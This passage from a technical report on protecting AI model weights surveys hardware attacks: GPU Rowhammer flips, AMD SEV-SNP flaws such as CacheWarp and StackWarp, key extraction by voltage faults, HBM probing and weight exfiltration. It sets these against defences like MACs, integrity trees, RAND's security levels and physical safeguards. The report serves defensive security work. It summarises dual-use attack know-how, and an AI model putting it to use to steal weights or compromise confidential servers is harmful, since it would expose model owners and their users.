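The attacker also needs weak cells in the right places. At GPUThor's rate, about one bit in 75,000 on an A6000 can flip, and most of those flip in only one direction. GPUHammer's rate was one in 540 million. To place 25 chosen bits on suitable cells, the attacker would therefore have to move parts of the model around in memory, which is much harder than trying random positions until accuracy collapses, as GPUHammer did.

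### What each defence does with a flipped bit

NVIDIA recommends that owners of these cards turn on error correction. Lin and colleagues infer from the A6000's behaviour that it stores one byte of error-correcting code for every 16 bytes of data. The code can correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error at another position, in which case the card flips a correct bit, reports a successful correction and returns data with four wrong bits.

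| Defence | One flip | Two flips in 16 bytes | Three flips in 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong bit | Wrong bits | Wrong bits |
| Error correction on the A6000 | Repaired | Error, and the GPU stops | Can pass as repaired |
| AES-XTS alone | Noise | Noise | Noise |
| Counter mode alone | Wrong bit | Wrong bits | Wrong bits |
| MAC | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Error correction and a MAC | Repaired | Alarm | Alarm |

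With AES-XTS, a bit flip in the ciphertext scrambles the whole 16-byte block that contains it. This would hinder an attack on page tables more than an attack on weights. An entry for a large page on these GPUs is 16 bytes long, the size of one block, so a flip would scramble the entire entry and the attacker could not predict where it pointed. In a block of eight 16-bit weights, the same scrambling can still ruin a model. Counter mode without a MAC gives no protection here, because a flipped ciphertext bit flips the same bit in the plaintext.

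A MAC is enough to detect bit flips in data, because Rowhammer cannot restore an old line together with its old MAC. The integrity tree protects the counters, which a software-only attacker could in principle roll back with a single bit flip.

The same reasoning applies to the server's main memory, where the insider chooses which rows are next to a confidential VM. Researchers have flipped bits in DDR5 and defeated error correction on DDR4 server modules. After such a flip, a VM protected by TDX in its default mode would read random data without warning. In CI mode, the 28-bit MAC would prevent this.

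#### The price of error correction

In Lin and colleagues' benchmarks on an A6000, error correction slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12 per cent. The codes also take up about 6 per cent of the card's memory. With error correction off, three such cards hold the 140 GB example model with 4 GB to spare. With it on, they hold only 135 GB, so the owner needs a fourth. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies renting out these cards with error correction off by default, which is unsurprising given these drawbacks.

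In simulations, MGX's encryption and MACs together add a performance overhead of 3 to 5 per cent. Nobody has measured this on a real GPU, but it suggests that detecting every bit flip need not have a higher overhead than correcting only some of them.

#### An alarm that comes too late

In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of an A6000 with error correction on, causing 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct and one that it did not detect. Each detected error stopped the GPU until someone reset it. At about one such error an hour, with 18 minutes to recover from each, the attack would keep a cloud server down for more than a fifth of the day.

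They also used the errors to take over the host. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 changed a part of a page-table entry that an attacker could exploit, and so did the undetected one. After detecting an error, the GPU kept running programs for up to 10 milliseconds, during which they could use the corrupted entry. The attacker needed less than one millisecond to gain root on a host without an IOMMU. The undetected error caused no crash, so it also worked against a host with the IOMMU on. Finding usable cells took four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes.

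A MAC would have caught all 95 errors, but it would not have removed the 10-millisecond delay unless the GPU also stopped immediately. Integrity trees that let a program use data before the check finishes carry the same risk if the hardware doesn't contain the consequences.

### Faults on the trusted side of the chip

An administrator who controls the hypervisor has other ways to attack a confidential VM, because the processor must block their access to the VM while still letting them control almost everything else. Four attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP exploited mistakes in this division of control.

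**CacheWarp (2024).** Researchers at CISPA, a German research centre, and their partners found that the hypervisor could make the processor discard data that a VM had just written to the cache, before the data reached memory, so the VM kept using the old value. They used this to log in to a VM without a password, become root and recover a private key. AMD fixed third-generation EPYC processors with new microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor's circuits. It did not fix older ones because AMD had never claimed that their versions of SEV protected integrity.

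**RMPocalypse (2025).** When SEV-SNP starts, AMD's security processor sets up the reverse map table, which records who owns each page. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that the table was partly unprotected during this step. A hostile hypervisor could overwrite eight bytes of it to undermine every later check, then forge attestation or switch a VM to debug mode. AMD released firmware fixes.

**Fabricked (2026)** misuses the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor, to discard the writes that set up the same table. The host's firmware configures some of the network's routes, and if those routes are wrong, the security processor's writes are lost. The attack gave full access to VMs until AMD released a fix.

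*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hypervisor running beside a VM on the same processor core could shift the VM's stack pointer by changing a processor setting, without seeing any plaintext. The stack pointer holds the address where a program keeps temporary values and the place it should return to. Two programs running on one core at once share the stack engine, which helps track this pointer. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers recovered an RSA private key from one faulty signature, got past password checks and ran code in a VM's kernel. CISPA lists all AMD Zen generations from 1 to 5 as affected. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, and planned patches for some embedded processors for April 2026.

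An attacker who gains root access inside the owner's VM can copy the decrypted weights or the data key like any other file. The attestation report still looks correct after a CacheWarp or StackWarp attack because it describes the software the VM started with.

AMD's attestation reports include firmware and microcode versions, so a key management service can refuse to release a key to an unpatched server. Owners should require this check, since the person who installs the updates may be the insider they are worried about.

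### Why an integrity tree would not detect these faults

An integrity tree guarantees that a read from DRAM returns what the memory controller last wrote there, but not that the controller should have written it. A value that StackWarp puts in the wrong place, or the eight false bytes in RMPocalypse, would get a current counter and a valid MAC, like the forged launch measurement in DDRop. In Fabricked, the security processor's writes never reach the controller, so no counter changes and the attacker's old values still pass the integrity check.

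CacheWarp is the hardest attack to classify because it makes the victim read stale data, which an integrity tree is meant to detect. Suppose a line of a VM's memory has counter value 7. The program writes a new value to the line, and the hypervisor makes the processor discard it before it leaves the cache. When the program reads the line again, the controller fetches the old value from DRAM and checks it under counter 7. The check correctly passes at every level of the tree because the controller never received a newer value.

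In DDRop, by contrast, the interposer drops the write after it leaves the chip. By then a controller with a tree would have raised the counter to 8, so the old line would fail verification. The tree can detect the loss of a write only if the write reached the controller. To catch CacheWarp, the processor would have to raise the counter each time a program changed a line in the cache, which would give up much of the benefit of having a cache. Fixing the discarding operation would add far less overhead.

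A processor that combined such an operation with an integrity tree would also have to prevent attackers from discarding the tree's newest counters, which sit in the metadata cache and may not reach DRAM for some time. If an attacker could discard them, the controller would fall back to older counters that still matched their parent. Old data restored alongside those counters would pass verification, and the next write would reuse an encryption pad. The argument for freshness assumes that nobody can alter what the chip holds, and discarding a counter has the same effect as altering it.

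## Assessments of determined attackers and of physical safeguards

Assessments of what a state could do to a server's memory rest largely on expert judgement, as does most advice on the guards, enclosures and inspections that might make up for the missing freshness check.

### RAND's five security levels

Later work mostly builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research institute RAND (2024). RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then described five security levels, each for a stronger class of attacker than the last.

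| Level | Attackers it should stop | Weights in use | Physical security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No special protection | An ordinary cloud data centre |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | No special protection | Guards and a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines and restricted interfaces | Two locked or staffed barriers, and monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices |
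| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing that resists physical attack | Guarding that stops any one or two people from getting in unapproved |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A sealed hardware module or a completely isolated network | Armed guards, nobody alone with a machine, and weekly inspections |

For confidential computing at SL4, RAND requires a TEE that withstands physical attacks. The TEE must also generate the key that encrypts the weights, never release that key, and run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs did not meet the physical condition. TEE.fail and DDRop have since shown that Intel's and AMD's server processors do not meet it either. A confidential server bought today therefore falls short of SL4, which is meant to defend against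 intelligence agencies' routine operations rather than their best efforts.

RAND assessed the theft of model weights but not their integrity. DDRop has since shown that an attacker can steal data by making memory return stale contents, so an owner aiming for RAND's SL4 also needs freshness protection, which ensures that each read returns the latest data written.

For SL5, RAND recommends a new kind of hardware security module (HSM). An HSM is a sealed device that uses a secret key without revealing it. The new kind would hold the weights themselves and perform only inference and fine-tuning. RAND knew of no working example and judged SL5 unattainable at the time. RAND also recommends that the enclosure meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", which must be a mistake because that American standard has only four levels.

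The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Almost all of them favoured confidential computing as the next step. They said so in mid-2024, before researchers published BadRAM, TEE.fail or DDRop, so their agreement supports the idea of confidential computing more than the products now on sale.

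### Work on the highest level since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is turning RAND's top security level into a detailed standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers only measures with long lead times. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, who could easily afford either a $159 interposer or a $170,000 one.

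The draft requires tamper protection for an accelerator's memory as well as its compute cores, because both hold data unencrypted. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed, since new security hardware takes years to develop. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which leaves little time to develop that hardware.

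*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked the field's priorities. They put confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies, and the paper discloses that they could profit from its recommendations.

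These assessments also share many of their authors and advisers. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, wrote the confidential inference design with Anthropic. One of Irregular's founders co-wrote the RAND study, and Thiergart and colleagues thank another as a contributor. The assessments' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework for weights to research ideas and proposes five similar levels. A person can give away some of these ideas in a brief conversation, which memory encryption cannot prevent.

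### What AI laboratories have published

Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeat RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5. They add that the owner of a dangerous model may want to seal its weights from the start of training, so that even the owner's staff cannot read them directly. They also expect the cloud company to guarantee that nobody has obtained the hardware's root signing key. TEE.fail shows that such a guarantee covers little, because a cloud company can't guard processors that attackers have bought.

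Their design allows two ways of getting weights to a GPU. One is to re-encrypt them in a confidential VM, as NVIDIA's products do. The other is to give the decryption key only to the accelerator, so that the CPU just forwards ciphertext. The server's DDR5 memory would then never contain the plaintext weights or their key, so neither TEE.fail nor DDRop could extract them from it.

Thiergart and colleagues say Blackwell GPUs can't yet work this way because their memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's TEE. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the CPU. They also warn of composition attacks, in which a hostile host combines permitted operations to extract the weights. Two possible defences are firmware that accepts only approved sequences of operations, and large, verified kernels that leave the host no separate operations to combine.

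Anthropic presents its work mainly as protection for customers' data. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) says the company is "researching and building" technology that would guarantee users' trust cryptographically, which is a statement of intent rather than evidence about a running service. The forum essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives one person's forecast, a probability of about 70 per cent that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. The essay argues that anyone trying to steal model weights would then have to break the same protections that guard users' queries. However, one successful attack on those shared protections could expose both the weights and the queries.

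### Who is responsible for physical attacks

Intel says that fuller protection would cost its customers too much, and AMD relies on a data centre's other security layers. Their position has practical merits, because a physical attack reaches one server at a time and exposes the attacker to guards and cameras, whereas a software flaw can affect every server of the same type. Any line between the physical attacks a processor should resist and those it need not would also be somewhat arbitrary. A processor with an integrity tree would detect DDRop, but someone at the rack could still tamper with its power supply.

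De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that manufacturers offer confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider itself. The provider employs the technicians, chooses the suppliers and has to obey court orders. Customers who must rely on its building security still have to trust the provider, which they bought confidential computing to avoid.

The industry's own definition partly supports the researchers. It comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members include Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Bertani and colleagues summarise the aim as making attacks uneconomic. The consortium counts "bus and cache monitoring" among the basic physical attacks that are in scope and leaves out sophisticated ones. It treats replay as a grey area and lets each manufacturer decide whether to cover it. TEE.fail's board monitors a memory bus, so it seems to be in scope for the consortium even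 though Intel and AMD exclude it. DDRop falls into the grey area.

Both attacks look cheap compared with the value of a leading model. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. De Meulemeester and colleagues have released their circuit diagrams and firmware, so another attacker could skip much of the development work. Bribing a technician or placing one in the data centre would cost far more than the board, but probably far less than training the model.

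The manufacturers' exclusion matters relatively little to an AI company with its own data centre, which can hire guards and check their work. A company that rents servers can't do this, and confidential computing was designed for that kind of customer.

Intel's argument about overhead is also weaker for model weights than for servers in general. In simulation, memory-intensive programs lost about a quarter of their speed with an integrity tree, which few cloud customers would accept, whereas reading weights in order should be only about 2 per cent slower. But Intel sells the same memory controller to everyone, and owners of model weights are a small part of that market. An integrity tree that customers could switch off might satisfy both groups, though it would still take up space on the chip.

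### Whether an attacker can read HBM

A DDR5 module has 288 contacts, 0.85 millimetres apart, in a socket that anyone can open. HBM has no socket, and each stack exchanges data with the GPU over 1,024 lines. These lines run through solder bumps about 0.055 millimetres apart into a slab of silicon beneath the stack and the GPU. A probe would have to reach them without breaking them, on a GPU that draws up to 700 watts and needs its heat sink in place.

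On an H100, the attacker would at least not need a key, because the weights in HBM are in plaintext. An H100 with HBM3 has 80 memory channels of 1 GB each, so a probe on one channel would reveal less than a hundredth of the 140 GB example model. The attacker could probe the channels one at a time, or divide them among several GPUs that serve the same model. The HBM standard also specifies a test port on each stack, which might be an easier way to read the weights if the finished GPU leaves it accessible.

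Cold-boot attacks are another possibility. In 2008, a Princeton-led team showed that DRAM modules keep their data for seconds after losing power, and for much longer when cold. An attacker could therefore chill a module, move it to another computer and read it. Encryption defeats this attack on a confidential server's DDR5 memory. HBM without encryption would be a better target, but it can't be unplugged, and the heat needed to desolder a stack makes DRAM lose its data faster. Restarting the GPU with the stack in place should also fail, because NVIDIA's firmware wipes the memory before unlocking it. An attacker would have to make the GPU skip the wipe.

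A well-equipped laboratory could open a new GPU on its own premises, attach probes, close the package and slip the GPU into a delivery. The altered GPU would still have its genuine key and firmware, so it would pass attestation and receive the weights. The laboratory would probably try this before attacking a GPU already running in someone else's data centre.

The public evidence does not settle whether a determined attacker could read plaintext from HBM inside the package. Gu and colleagues and Yang and Jog all treat the package as a strong barrier, but neither team tested it. A failed attempt by a capable laboratory would be much stronger evidence. An owner worried only about technicians can reasonably rely on the package, but one worried about states should assume that reading the plaintext is difficult, though not impossible.

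### Attacks on the processor chip

An integrity tree offers no protection against someone who can interfere with the chip that holds its root and keys. One of the cheaper methods is a voltage fault, a brief drop in the supply voltage that makes circuits miscalculate. If the attacker times the drop well, the processor may skip a security check or produce a faulty result that reveals a key.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Birmingham used this method on Intel processors with the first version of SGX. They attached a small board to the link between the processor and its voltage regulator, caused errors inside enclaves and recovered cryptographic keys. The processors' integrity tree could not detect the attack because the errors happened in the cores, and memory still contained exactly what the processor had written.

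In the same year, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used voltage faults to run their own code on the security processor inside three generations of AMD's server chips. They extracted the secrets from which those chips derive their attestation keys. As in the TEE.fail scenario, they could then forge attestation reports without touching the victim's server. Newer chips may resist such faults better, but the experiment showed that an attacker can get at keys inside a chip without opening the package.

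A state laboratory could also try to read the key from the chip's fuses under a microscope. Thiergart and colleagues describe a key of this kind as the accelerator's "unforgeable identity", but the identity is unforgeable only while nobody can read the key. If the owner's key management service (KMS) accepts any genuine GPU, extracting the key from one GPU is enough to obtain the weights, provided that the laboratory can also forge the CPU's report. Extracting a key would be easier than tapping 140 HBM channels, so encrypting HBM would not by itself keep out a state.

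### Physical and procedural safeguards

The table shows how much each safeguard would probably help against three kinds of attack. These assessments are inferred from how the attacks work, not from tests.

| Safeguard | Key taken from a thief's own server | Board fitted in the owner's server | GPU altered before delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure that erases keys when opened | No help | Stops it if the memory is inside | No help |
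| Two-person access | No help | Stops a technician acting alone | No help |
| Inspection | No help | May find the board | May find the change |
| Proof of location | Helps a little | No help | No help |
| Keys bound to one facility | Stops it | No help | No help |
| Limit on outgoing data | Slows copying of the weights file | Slows copying over the network | Slows copying over the network |

#### Enclosures

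Banks and certificate authorities have long kept their most valuable keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), some of which erase the keys when a sensor detects drilling or opening. RAND uses HSMs as its precedent for protecting weights. But an HSM is a small box that protects a few keys. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so air or coolant has to flow through its enclosure, and technicians have to open it to replace failed parts.

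Erasing the data would be the easier part, because a GPU writing at 3 TB/s could overwrite 80 GB of HBM in about 27 milliseconds, faster than anyone could cool or open the package. The enclosure would need its own power supply for the erasure, because an intruder might cut the mains first. It would also have to withstand an attacker with unlimited time. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists armed break-ins and military takeover among the physical threats to AI systems.

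#### Two-person access

Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people in any area that contains the weights, and would have visiting suppliers escorted at all times. These measures should stop a lone insider from fitting an interposer, but not two insiders working together, or staff whose employer tells them to comply with a court order.

There is little evidence on how well insiders can be detected. RAND cites a US defence department report in which colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. This suggests that watchful colleagues help, but also that most of these employees gave no sign that anyone noticed. The figure excludes employees who were never caught. Thiergart and colleagues say that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help.

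#### Inspection

Nertney writes that manufacturers give customers ways to detect meaningful changes to hardware during shipping. However, attestation would miss extra circuits on a memory module. Thiergart and colleagues want X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. RAND's SL5 includes weekly inspections for drill holes and replaced cables.

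Owners should check every memory module in the servers that handle weights or their keys, and compare each with a known good one, because spot checks are likely to miss an altered module. If one module in a delivery of 1,000 has been altered, an inspector who X-rays 100 of them has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. An attacker may need only one altered module to replay a stale page table.

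#### Location and keys

A KMS could try to confirm that a server is in the right building by timing its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from within 100 kilometres. This would reject a thief on another continent, but a thief with a copied key could pass the check from a nearby building, because the timing shows only that something holding the key is nearby.

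Binding keys to a facility is more reliable. The owner can put the KMS on an internal network with no outside connection, so a thief outside the facility can't send it a forged report. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires each group of machines with access to the weights to be in a single building on such a network. RAND's condition for SL4 is stricter. It requires that the key never leave its TEE, so the key can't be released to an impostor. If the chip fails, however, the key is lost, so the owner needs another protected copy of the weights. Neither measure stops someone who installs a board inside the building.

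#### Limits on outgoing data

RAND suggests that hardware should limit all the data leaving an SL4 site to about 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For the example model, that is 7 GB a year, so a complete copy would take 20 years. A thief could compress the weights from 16 to 4 bits each and finish in five years, so RAND recommends a large safety margin.

The same limit would apply to the model's answers. At four bytes per token, 7 GB a year allows about 55 tokens a second, little more than a single user might receive. A 2 TB model could produce about 800 tokens a second under the same rule, still far too few for a popular service. RAND's experts understandably argued heatedly over this measure, which suits a laboratory that uses its model for internal research much better than one that sells access to the public. Thiergart and colleagues propose saving bandwidth by removing the model's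 intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the site.

A fixed limit can also be too high for a small model. RAND would allow up to 50 GB a month to leave an isolated SL5 network, with several people reviewing each transfer. Frontier models were already reaching terabytes when RAND chose that figure, but the entire 140 GB example model could be transferred out within the limit in under three months.

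No practical limit on outbound data can stop a 32-byte decryption key from leaking, because the key is no larger than eight tokens of text. The owner therefore has to keep every encrypted copy of the weights behind the same barrier as the key.
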